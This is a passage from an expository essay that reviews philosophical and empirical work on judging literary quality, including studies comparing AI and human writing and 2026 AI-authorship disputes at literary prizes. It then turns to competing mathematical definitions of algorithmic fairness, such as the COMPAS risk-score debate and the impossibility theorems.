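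Another reply starts from books that have lasted. Hume observed that the same Homer who pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier still pleased Paris and London. If a work survives so many changes of fashion, religion and government, its appeal probably doesn't depend on any of them. People can then look for critics who appreciate such works and trust their judgement of new ones. Jerrold Levinson developed this reply in *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), where he also asked why a reader who enjoys lesser books should care what ideal critics prefer. He answered that critics who appreciate the lasting masterpieces are good guides to which other works can be more rewarding.

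The test of time is the weak point in Hume's procedure. In *Contingencies of Value* (1988), the literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith argued that once a work becomes a classic, schools, publishers and other writers keep it in circulation, and it helps to shape the taste by which later readers judge it. If she is right, Homer's survival partly reflects what schools chose to teach. This doesn't make Hume's procedure useless, but the works used to pick the judges are less independent of earlier judges than they seem.

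### Kant's antinomy of taste

Kant doubted that any survey of critics could justify a claim about beauty. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he noted that someone who says Canary wine is agreeable will accept the correction "agreeable to me", but someone who calls a poem beautiful won't, because they are demanding that everyone else agree. The speaker can't enforce that demand. Kant described a listener who doesn't enjoy a poem, while its author quotes famous critics and their rules. The listener would rather conclude that the rules are false, or don't apply, than judge the poem by them.

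Kant presented the difficulty as an *antinomy*, a pair of claims that both seem true and contradict each other:

- *Thesis*: a judgement of taste does not rest on concepts, since otherwise people could settle it by proof.
- *Antithesis*: a judgement of taste does rest on concepts, since otherwise people could not even quarrel about it and claim one another's agreement.

Kant resolved the antinomy of taste by distinguishing determinate concepts from indeterminate ones. The concept of a triangle is determinate, so anyone can use it to check whether a figure is a triangle. He thought taste rests on an indeterminate concept of something that underlies both nature and human beings, and nobody can derive a criterion from it. He also gave a psychological explanation of why everyone should be able to share the pleasure of beautiful things. They set imagination and understanding into free play, and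 everyone needs those two faculties to know anything.

Kant's explanation has a gap, which Paul Guyer criticized in *Kant and the Claims of Taste* (1979). Two people may have the same faculties, but the same poem may not set those faculties into play in both of them. Still, Kant's view shows why someone might reject every proposed checker for poetry but keep arguing about poems.

Kant's demand concerns how other people ought to respond, so evidence of how they do respond can't refute it. Hume's standard is the joint verdict of qualified judges, which exists only if they at least roughly agree, so evidence of wide disagreement among them would count against it.

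### What the book contributes to its rating

Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025), in *Are some books better than others?*, measured convergence among ordinary readers. They collected 566,121 star ratings that 67,012 users of the website Goodreads had given to 49,674 books, and fitted a model in which each rating is a sum:

rating = overall average + book effect + reader effect + remainder

Some readers tend to give higher ratings than others whatever the book, and these differences between readers accounted for 30.28% of the variance in ratings. Differences between the books themselves accounted for 3.53%, below the 5% to 9% the researchers had predicted before looking at the data. They conclude that a stranger's rating is almost no help in predicting whether someone else will enjoy the book.

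The 30% reflects how generous readers are with stars, not which books they prefer. A reader who gives nearly everything five stars and one who gives nearly everything two both have large reader effects, but they might rank the books in the same order. The remaining two thirds includes taste in the usual sense, meaning a preference for one book over another that other readers don't share. It also includes noise, which the model can't separate from taste. Dropping the reader effect from the total raises the book's share only to about 5%, so the main finding still holds.

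Other features of the data lower the book's share. Readers choose books they expect to like, and most books on Goodreads have already passed an editor. A magazine such as *Diabolical Plots* would presumably find more agreement about all its submissions than about the few it accepts. Goodreads users also don't have to show that they have read what they rate.

Practised reviewers agreed more. Among the 5,464 users who had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews, the book's share was 7.67%, about twice the figure for everyone, and the reader's share fell to 18.19%. Hume would expect a change in this direction, though the effect is small. Frequent reviewers may also have picked up opinions from one another.

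Averaging many people's ratings makes a small book effect visible, because individual quirks tend to cancel out. If ratings are independent, Rosenbusch and Korthals's shares imply that it takes about 27 ordinary ratings, or about 12 from practised reviewers, before half the variation in books' averages reflects consistent differences between books. An average rating can therefore be fairly stable even when any two raters barely agree. It may not measure merit, however, since an author's fame would also produce a consistent difference between books.

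### Dutch novels without their covers

The Dutch project *The Riddle of Literary Quality* asked about 14,000 readers to rate how literary they found novels they had read, on a scale from 1 to 7. The survey covered 401 novels and showed readers only the author and title as a reminder. *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (van Cranenburgh and Koolen, 2020) reports that a statistical model using only the novels' text, including word pairs and fragments of sentence structure, explained 61% of the variation in their ratings.

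This percentage can't be compared directly with the 3.53% from Goodreads because the two have different bases. The Dutch model predicted each novel's *average* rating, in which most differences between individual readers cancel out. The ratings also measured different things, since a reader can hate a novel they consider highly literary. Goodreads users scored how much they liked a book, while the Dutch readers placed it on a scale from not at all literary to very literary.

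The model's success shows that average ratings follow strong patterns in the text. It doesn't show that readers respond to those patterns, because sentence structure also indicates genre, and readers may rate a thriller lower because of its genre. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen therefore ran a small blind test in which 48 people ranked 250-word passages from eight novels, without author or title and with the main characters' names reduced to initials. Most participants' rankings correlated at above 0.4 with the survey's, and the same novels came first and last, but two thrillers rose to third and fourth place. The gap between male and female authors also narrowed. In the full survey, literary novels by women had scored half a point lower on average than those by men.

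Reputation and genre probably influenced the survey, then, although readers also can't see the plot in a short passage, which may be why some of the thrillers did better. The participants' comments reveal more than the rankings. One passage contains the line "I am Mrs Pacman" and a burst of biting and swallowing, which many readers singled out. One reader gave the passage 6 out of 7 and praised its surprises, while another gave it 1 and called it a hodgepodge. Both had noticed the same thing, so delicacy in Hume's sense doesn't explain the difference.

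### Readers who weigh the same qualities differently

One way to describe such readers is to give each of them a separate formula. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, start from a weighted sum, much like the score that traded months of survival against pain. Reader j's score for a text is

U_j = w_j1 x_1 + w_j2 x_2 + … + w_jd x_d

where each x is a measured feature of the text and each w is the weight that this reader gives it. They measured 17 features, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, coherence and emotional variation, in 1,471 stories and synopses from five earlier studies with 101 readers. For each reader they trained a separate model to predict which of two texts the reader had rated higher, and then grouped readers whose models relied on similar features.

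The readers fell into two groups: mostly non-experts, who prioritised readability and rich language, and mostly experts, who prioritised the development of themes, variety of rhetoric and the movement of feeling. This difference could explain why earlier studies, which had asked different readers, disagreed about whether AI writes as well as people. A method that lets the effect of one feature depend on the others predicted readers' choices better than a weighted sum did, as Sibley's examples would suggest.

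The link with expertise is uncertain because each of the five studies recruited one kind of reader and used its own texts. For example, the business students judged film synopses, while one group of critics judged stories from *The New Yorker* alongside AI imitations. The differences between the two profiles may therefore partly reflect the texts rather than the readers' expertise. The measure of importance also shows only how much a feature helped to predict a reader's choices, so of two readers who both care about sentence length, one might prefer long sentences and the other short ones.

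In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates read the same 60 pairs of AI-written stories and chose between them on five qualities, including empathy and narrative complexity, and then overall. They agreed on 53.8% of choices, where random choices would give 50%, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.070. An earlier study of the same five qualities reported an alpha of about 0.72, but its stories differed much more in quality, which left less room for taste and noise. The readers' overall choices were related to their choices on the separate qualities in recurring patterns. This suggests that they weren't choosing at random, though seven people are too few to establish types of reader.

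An ensemble of AI judges also compared the same pairs. It preferred the newer "reasoning" model's story in 59 of the 60, and each of its five configurations favored that model. It gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences. The AI judges agreed with each other more than any other judges in the study did, but agreement alone does not show competence.

Professionals do agree on some criteria. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues asked 28 designers and video makers to judge AI-made advertisements, web pages, apps and product videos. They agreed more about whether an output followed the instructions than about its visual appeal, and agreed strongly about faults such as illegible text. Agreement on advertising images rose from 0.345 to 0.549, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, as the work neared completion and attention turned to details such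 as typography. Agreement on web pages fell from 0.484 to 0.333, because by the last stage all the pages worked and people chose the one they liked.

The web page results suggest one reason literary prizes are so contentious, although design isn't fiction and the groups were small. A first reader of unsolicited stories can reject many for faults that most competent people would recognise. Those stories are gone by the time there is a shortlist, so the judges have to choose among works with few such faults to separate them.

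### Trained readers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether training matters. The researchers asked writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the main American degree in creative writing, to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They gave three AI models from 2024, since superseded, the same instructions and some examples. Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style.

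Twenty-eight MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 judgements of human and AI excerpts. The trained readers had also written the human excerpts, but never judged their own. On quality, they strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers preferred the AI's. On style, the trained readers again favoured the human excerpts, and the general readers had no clear preference.

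The researchers then *fine-tuned* ChatGPT, which means that they trained it further, on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 of the authors. Now both groups preferred the AI. The figures for writing quality were:

| Readers | AI excerpts | Odds ratio | AI chosen in | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | prompted only | 0.13 | about 27% of pairs | 0.41 |
| General | prompted only | 1.82 | about 57% | 0.08 |
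| MFA-trained | fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General | fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI. The ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they are because they divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. A reader who picks the AI excerpt in 58% of pairs has odds of 1.38 (0.58/0.42) of choosing it and 0.72 (0.42/0.58) of choosing the human one, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.9. The shares for the prompted excerpts are calculated from their odds ratios in the same way. For style, fine-tuning raised the odds ratio from 0.16 to 8.16 among trained readers and from 1.06 to 16.65 among general readers.

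The kappas are the most directly relevant to Hume. With a kappa of 0.08, knowing which excerpt one general reader preferred barely helps predict another's choice, even though the group as a whole leaned towards the AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected low agreement, reasoning that general readers have diverse tastes, but careless reading could also produce it.

A shared dislike of AI prose could explain the trained readers' kappa of 0.41 on the prompted excerpts, but it can't easily explain their agreement after fine-tuning. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, identified 97% of the prompted excerpts, and the more confident it was, the less the trained readers liked the excerpt. After fine-tuning, Pangram identified only 3% and the trained readers' choices were split 58 to 42, yet their kappa rose to 0.67. They were agreeing about which particular excerpts were better, sometimes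 the human one and sometimes the AI one.

The trained readers' agreement is harder to interpret. They had practised and made many comparisons, as Hume required, but they came from leading American writing programmes, where they may have learned the same conventions. Hume would have asked whether their agreement reflected perception or a shared prejudice. Comparing their judgements with those of trained readers from Lagos or Kolkata would help answer this. Measured features of style, chiefly the density of clichés, accounted for only 16.4% of the link between detectability and the trained readers' dislike of prompted prose, so most of what they were responding to remains unidentified.

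Practice seems to make readers agree more, both in this study and on Goodreads. The standard in a data set of literary preferences, such as LitBench or WritingPreferenceBench, therefore depends on whose choices it records, and the choices alone don't determine whose should count.

### Does it matter who wrote it?

Everyone in the MFA study judged the words on the page. A literary prize in 2026 raised the question of whether that is enough.

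In May, the magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. A team of readers and five judges had cut 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five (The Free Press, 2026). The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, about a man who has tried and failed to kill his wife. The judges praised its "voice of restraint and quiet authority" and its "precise yet richly evocative" language (The Week, *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*).

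People online soon alleged that ChatGPT had written it. The Spectator Australia quotes the researcher Nabeel Qureshi, who pointed to repeated sentences of the form "Not X, not Y, but Z". It also quotes the academic Ethan Mollick, who said that Pangram had flagged the story at 100%. Scroll.in reported that a Pangram researcher said two other regional winners also appeared to be wholly or partly AI-written. Nazir insists the story is his own work, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), and the other writers also rejected the accusations.

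*Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing, pointed out that the magazine had no part in choosing the winners. Rausing (2026) said staff had shown the story to Claude, which replied that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human" but picked out passages that didn't fit the pattern. She added that such a critique might itself reflect AI bias, and that the truth might never be known. The stories stayed online for the time being. *Granta*'s board later ended all its external publishing partnerships, saying it did so to protect the magazine's editorial integrity.

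The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month on a review. Staff interviewed all five winners and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. The foundation didn't use detection software because it had concerns about consent and ownership, and because it thought such tools can't give conclusive evidence on their own. Its director-general, Farook (2026), wrote in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, "We are satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories." Nazir later won the overall prize. He said he had written six or seven drafts, often by dictating into his phone, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

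Nobody has proved the allegation. A flag from Pangram is some evidence, since the program never misclassified a human excerpt in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues. But writers from American MFA programmes wrote those excerpts, and the program may be less accurate on a Trinidadian story. The foundation had other evidence, the records of how the stories developed, but it hasn't published enough detail for others to check its conclusion.

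One view is that a story the judges admired would be no worse if a model had written it, because the words would be the same. Language that was precise before anyone asked about its origin is still precise afterwards. Hume wanted critics to set aside any friendship or enmity towards the author, and reading without names, as *SmokeLong*'s editors do, makes that easier.

The philosopher Denis Dutton gave the opposing answer in *Artistic Crimes* (1979), an essay on forgery. He argued that every work of art is also a performance, the result of someone's effort to solve certain problems. A listener who admires a pianist's speed, and then learns that electronics produced it, was wrong about what the pianist achieved, even though the sound hasn't changed. Some of the judges' praise for Nazir's story also depends on how it was made, since "restraint" implies that a writer could have said more and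 decided against it. Reading without names doesn't remove that assumption, because it hides only which person wrote the story.

Both answers seem right about different things. Authorship doesn't affect whether an ending is moving, but it does affect what a reader can admire as an achievement, and prizes reward achievement as well as text. A function that scores stories from their text alone must give identical texts identical scores. If it matters who wrote them, the function is incomplete, however well it predicts what readers think of the words.

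Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text may also affect how they judge it. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 keen readers to compare human and AI translations of long extracts from 15 novels. The readers identified the AI version in 17 of 30 comparisons, little better than guessing, and tended to prefer whichever version they believed to be human. They may have liked a version because they thought a person had made it, or assumed a person had made it because they liked it. When they compared the translations one passage at a time, they chose the human one in 522 of 772 cases, so the wording also affected their preferences, even though they couldn't reliably tell which version was AI.

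If suspecting that AI wrote a story lowers a reader's opinion of it, it matters which writers are suspected. In October, a writer in *The Atlantic* suggested that AI had written "The Blue Fighter" by the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, which had won the Caine Prize for African Writing. Kundizeza denied it. In NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), the prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, called the pattern of accusations racism, since many of the writers accused during the year were Black. NPR also notes that a 2023 study found AI detectors biased against non-native writers of English, but that most studies of Pangram, a later detector, have not found this bias. Even an unbiased detector could harm some writers more than others if people mainly use it to check their work.

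The Caine Prize commissioned a forensic analysis of Kundizeza's drafts, which recorded up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The prize found no evidence of generative AI and let the award stand, according to a statement of 11 November on its *Press* page. For 2027, it will require a declaration about AI use for every submission and give its judges guidance on raising concerns.

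## Fairness

Editors can't write down a formula for a good story, but there are dozens of formulas for a fair lending or bail decision, each precise enough for a program to calculate. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) reports over fifty proposed measures. Somebody has to choose one and decide which attribute, such as race or age, defines the groups to compare. Data scientists usually make both choices, not the people the decisions affect.

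### A dispute about risk scores

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for both races, because about the same share of black and white defendants with high-risk scores reoffended.

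Northpointe and ProPublica both had their figures right. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used the same Broward County, Florida, records to show that a tool that passed Northpointe's test there had to fail ProPublica's.

Suppose a court labels each defendant high or low risk and detains those with the high-risk label. Four quantities describe how the label works in any one group:

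- The *base rate*, p, is the share of the group who would reoffend.
- The *positive predictive value*, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk label who would reoffend.
- The *false positive rate*, FPR, is the share of people who would not reoffend but have a high-risk label anyway.
- The *false negative rate*, FNR, is the share of people who would reoffend but have a low-risk label.

For a lender, "reoffend" becomes "default on the loan" and "detain" becomes "refuse".

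Northpointe's test was equal predictive value, or *predictive parity*. A closely related measure, *calibration*, requires that a given score correspond to the same chance of reoffending in every group. For a high-or-low label, calibration guarantees equal predictive value. For a ten-point score it does not, because the people labelled high-risk in one group may have higher scores than those in the other. ProPublica's test was *equal error rates*, which requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. A simpler measure, *statistical parity* or *demographic parity*, requires only that the same share of each group get the high-risk label.

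### Why the measures conflict

The conflict follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN would reoffend, and the label catches a share (1 − FNR) of them. For every person it correctly labels high risk, it wrongly labels (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who would not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

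If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

If a court's predictions have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, its false positive rates will differ if the groups' base rates do. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people would reoffend and the court detains 400 of them. Those 400 are 80% of everyone it detains in that group, so it also detains 100 of the 500 who would not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.20. In a group with a base rate of 0.2, the court detains 160 of the 200 who would reoffend and 40 of the 800 who would not, a false positive rate of 0.05. A person who would not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be detained in the first group as in the second.

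The court could equalise the error rates by wrongly detaining 160 people in the low-rate group instead of 40. But then only half of that group's high-risk labels would be correct, compared with 80% in the other group. A judge who knew this would have good reason to take the label less seriously for defendants in the low-rate group.

In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If predictive values and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

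Lenders and courts can also move the cutoff for one group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case in which a single cutoff of 0.50 gives false positive rates of 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B, and false negative rates of 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering group B's cutoff to 0.30 brings both of its error rates close to group A's. But by Chouldechova's identity, it also cuts the predictive value in group B from 68.5% to about 54%. A person with an estimated risk of 0.4 is now labelled high-risk in group B but not in group A.

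### The general theorem and its exceptions

Chouldechova's result concerns a yes-or-no label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for probability scores. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score among people who would reoffend is the same in both groups, and so is the average among people who would not. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

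A few lines of algebra show why. Let x be the average score of people who would reoffend and y the average score of people who would not. If the scores are calibrated, the average score across the whole group equals its base rate, so

p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y.

Suppose x and y are the same in both groups. If x is below 1, only one value of p satisfies the equation, so the base rates must be equal. If x is 1, then y must be 0, which means prediction is perfect. Requiring only approximate fairness helps little, because Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that a system that nearly meets all three conditions must be close to one of these two exceptions.

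Base rates can change, though, if people respond to the rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply with a requirement, knowing that someone will classify them. A rule with equal error rates can then also have equal predictive value if it leads both groups to comply at the same rate. If compliance is systematically harder for one group, equal compliance requires higher stakes for that group. Otherwise equal stakes can be enough, though this may weaken the incentives the rule creates. The theorem still holds, since the rule works by making the base rates equal.

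### Treating similar people similarly

Equal rates for groups promise little to any one person. A lender could approve the same share of two groups while choosing creditworthy applicants from one and hopeless ones from the other. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe this kind of abuse, which a lender might even commit to prove a point about the group that then defaults. They proposed *individual fairness* instead, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. In symbols, for any two people x and y,

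D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

The distance between the two people for the task at hand is d(x, y), which ranges from 0 if they are alike in every relevant way to 1 if they are entirely different. M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for person x, and D measures how much M(x) and M(y) differ. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and the lender approves one with probability 0.7, it must approve the other with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8.

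A program can check this condition once it has the distances between applicants, but the applicants' files don't contain them. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) imagines a company with two jobs and three applicants. Two of the applicants have a year of relevant experience, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. Someone has to decide how much the extra degree separates them, and whether either is closer to the third applicant. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the distances or a civil rights organisation to propose them, and wanted them to be public and open to revision. Where nobody knows the true distances, they would accept the best approximation society can agree on.

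Many auditors also use a cutoff for how close two people must be to count as similar. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) notes that most researchers have worked on improving the distance measures and left this cutoff vague, which makes evaluations inconsistent.

Individual fairness can also conflict with equal treatment of groups. Dwork and her co-authors proved that individual fairness guarantees statistical parity only if the two groups, taken as whole populations, are similar by the chosen measure. If a bank measures similarity by income and one group is much poorer, the bank can treat similar people similarly and still refuse loans to a much larger share of that group.

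### Asking an arbiter who is similar

Nobody could list by hand how similar every pair of applicants is. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking a panel of experts about a small sample of pairs, but this can't guarantee fairness for the other pairs. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) worked out how to learn more from each answer. Her method relies on a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and can recognise similar cases without having to explain why they are similar.

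The arbiter answers two kinds of question. Deciding whether applicant a is more like b or more like c is fairly easy. Giving the distance between two applicants as a number is hard, and people struggle to do it consistently, so the method asks for few numbers:

1. Choose one applicant, r, as a reference point.
2. Use the easy questions to sort everyone else by how similar they are to r.
3. Ask for the numerical distance from r to the first and last people in the sorted list. If the two numbers are close, give everyone in between the same distance. If not, split the list in half and repeat.
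4. Estimate the distance between any two people as the difference between their distances from r.

If one applicant is 0.3 from r and another is 0.5 from r, they must be at least 0.2 apart. They could be much further apart, since people can differ from r in different ways. Ilvento therefore repeats the procedure with several reference points and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. Apart from a small rounding error, the estimates are never too high. If an estimate is too low, the lender only has to treat two people more alike than the arbiter required. A model can then learn to estimate new applicants' distances from the reference points, if the pattern in the arbiter's answers is simple enough to learn.

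The mathematics assumes one arbiter, or several who always agree. When arbiters differ slightly, Ilvento suggests using the smaller distance. If one says 0.30 and another says 0.35, the pair counts as 0.30 apart. When they disagree strongly, she recommends discussion, because the arbiters may have different expertise, someone may have made a mistake, or society may have no shared view. She calls such disagreement "a feature, not a bug", and would worry about any system that never produced it.

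Using the smaller distance would not be neutral if the arbiters disagreed widely. Suppose one arbiter puts two applicants 0.1 apart and another puts them 0.9 apart. The rule would use only the first arbiter's judgement, and the lender would have to ignore differences that the second considers decisive. Ilvento leaves open who should serve as an arbiter, including whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them.

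### Eliciting fairness one pair at a time

*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020) uses stakeholders' judgements about pairs of people instead of numerical distances between them. A stakeholder sees two people, A and B, and chooses one of four answers: treat them the same, treat A at least as well as B, treat B at least as well as A, or no constraint. The algorithm then searches for the most accurate model that is consistent with the answers.

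Stakeholders' answers may contradict one another, and the method doesn't require them to agree. Two settings allow some violations. The first, γ, is the difference in treatment that the algorithm allows for any pair. Suppose γ is 0.1, and a lender approves Bob 80% of the time and Alice 50% of the time, although some stakeholders wanted Alice treated at least as well as Bob. The gap of 0.3 exceeds γ by 0.2. If half the stakeholders asked for that constraint, the excess counts as 0.1. The second setting, η, limits the average of these weighted excesses across all the pairs that the stakeholders saw.

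Breaking a constraint therefore counts more when more people want it. If η is zero, every constraint must hold, however few people asked for it. A model can always satisfy all the constraints by giving every applicant the same chance, but then its decisions use no information about the applicants.

Jung and his co-authors tried the method on 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 pairs of defendants from the COMPAS records, without being told who had reoffended, and marked which pairs the model should treat equally. Some students' constraints barely reduced accuracy, while others forced a steep trade-off. The number of constraints explained only part of the difference. Among students who chose about 16 constraints, the resulting error rates still varied by nearly eight percentage points.

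Together the students imposed 1,432 constraints, which were as hard to reconcile with accuracy as any set could be. But when the algorithm could choose which constraints to break, it matched the accuracy of an unconstrained model with an average violation of only about 25%. Jung and colleagues infer that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. This is encouraging for an engineer, but the algorithm breaks the constraints that reduce accuracy most, and those may be the ones that matter most to the people who asked for them. As the researchers stress, the students were also not defendants, so the study tests the method and does not show what fairness in bail requires.

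### What people choose

Other researchers have asked people, directly or indirectly, which measure of fairness they prefer. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruited 100 online workers to judge predictions of crime and 100 to judge predictions of skin cancer. Each question showed ten people of different races and sexes, their actual outcomes, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory. After at most 20 questions, a program worked out which of four measures best matched their answers.

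Demographic parity matched 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. None of the other three measures matched more than 4%, and the remaining participants fitted none of the four. The researchers had expected most people to care about equal error rates in the crime scenario and equal accuracy in the cancer one. In a separate survey, people gave more weight to overall accuracy, and less to equality, when a mistake could shorten a life or lengthen a jail term.

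Demographic parity is also the easiest of the four measures to apply by eye, since it ignores actual outcomes and requires only a count of predictions. To test this explanation, Srivastava and colleagues calculated all four measures for a smaller group of participants. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 of 20 people for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer.

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) gave longer explanations, spending an hour with each of 18 people who had no background in AI and teaching them eight measures through an interactive model of credit ratings. By contrast with the previous study, nobody ranked demographic parity first. Seven people chose *conditional statistical parity*, which compares approval rates only among people who share a relevant feature, such as the same kind of job. Six chose *counterfactual fairness*, under which changing someone's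 age or sex in the data must not change the prediction. Five chose *consistency*, a version of treating similar people similarly. Two people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equal first.

The participants then met in three teams to agree on a measure. One team voted first, deadlocked between two measures, and reached a compromise through discussion. Another insisted on unanimity, but nobody would change their position, so the team combined the competing proposals. In the third, two members dominated the debate. All three teams chose a combination of conditional statistical parity and at least one individual measure, but they disagreed about the order, which matters when a model can't pass every test. Two teams would check groups first and use the individual measures as a backup, while the third would do the reverse.

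People's views also depend on why they think groups differ. For *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 85 people, mostly with some technical training, about a hypothetical system for detecting cancer. In a typical question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three combined systems, with accuracies of 88% for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

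Participants preferred equal results when the separate models were equally accurate or the question didn't give their accuracy. When the models differed in accuracy, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that preserved the gap. This preference was weaker when the race with better results also had more training data, which suggests that participants were less willing to accept a gap that might come from poor data collection.

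Participants tended to rate the system with 88% accuracy for both races below the unequal one, although the equal system was better for Race B and no worse for Race A. This result is hard to explain as a view about fairness. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the original figures as a baseline and judged departures from it. Participants may also have doubted that such an improvement was possible. The final sample was also small and selective, because most of the 380 people who started the survey dropped out or failed the checks for attention and consistency.

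These studies show that the way researchers pose the question affects which measure of fairness respondents prefer. They don't show that public opinion has changed, because they differ in their participants, scenarios and explanations. Srivastava and her co-authors argue that the most appropriate measure is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the given context. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that such surveys assume people are good judges of what is fair. Researchers who treat the answers as evidence about fairness need a reason to think that the respondents judge it well, and those who give the answers authority need a reason why online workers should decide for defendants.

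### Can human judgement resolve the conflict?

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the theorem applies equally to scores from an algorithm and scores from a system of human decision-makers. An experienced judge who weighs each case as a whole therefore cannot avoid the conflict either. A judge who sets bail by instinct still has a false positive rate and a predictive value for each group, even if nobody has calculated them.

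People can choose which condition to breach, often based on the purpose of the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives three examples. If a screening test only leads to a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most, because a missed case gets no further attention. If the decision is whether to detain someone, a false positive takes away a harmless person's liberty, which is a reason to equalise false positive rates. A doctor who applies one cutoff to every patient needs calibrated scores. People can also compromise by accepting a moderate gap in each measure, but then they have to decide how to weigh one gap against another.

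They can also change what the label is used for. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores direct people towards support instead of punishment. The same arithmetic applies, but unequal false positive rates then mean that one group gets more help it doesn't need, which is a much smaller wrong than unnecessary detention.

### Are all the measures worth satisfying?

Another reply is that a conflict between measures matters only if each of them really measures fairness. Statistical parity looks doubtful, because the lender who picks hopeless applicants from one group can still satisfy it, and Chouldechova found it hard to justify for predicting crime. Equal error rates face the subtler objection that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how the decision-maker treats its members. Tong and her co-authors take up this objection, known as *infra-marginality*,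 from earlier work.

A court can treat everyone with the same risk of reoffending identically and still have different error rates for different groups. For example, a court might know that each defendant's risk is exactly 60% or 20%, and detain anyone above 50%. In one group of 1,000, half the people are at 60%. The court detains those 500, of whom 200 would not have reoffended, and releases the other 500, of whom 400 would not have reoffended. Its false positive rate is 200 out of 600, or 33%. In another group of 1,000, only 100 people are at 60%, and the rate is 40 out of 760, or about 5%. In both groups, 60% of the people detained would have reoffended. To equalise the error rates, the court would have to treat people with the same risk differently because of their group.

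Unequal error rates alone are therefore weak evidence of bias, and someone who rejects them as a measure of fairness no longer faces this conflict. But meeting the other conditions also proves little. When two groups have the same base rate, a court can meet all three of Kleinberg's conditions by giving every defendant the same score without reading any of their files.

The objection also relies on accurate estimates of risk, but the COMPAS records count new arrests rather than new crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate the danger that black defendants pose. No measure calculated from the arrest records alone could reveal this.

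Even with perfect estimates that everyone accepts, people could disagree about whether the imaginary court should change its rule. The court detains a third of the harmless people in one group and a twentieth of those in the other. One person may think this fair because the court applied the same standard to everyone. Another may think it unfair that harmless people in one group are detained so much more often to protect the public, especially if past discrimination helped to raise that group's risk.

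## Medical trade-offs

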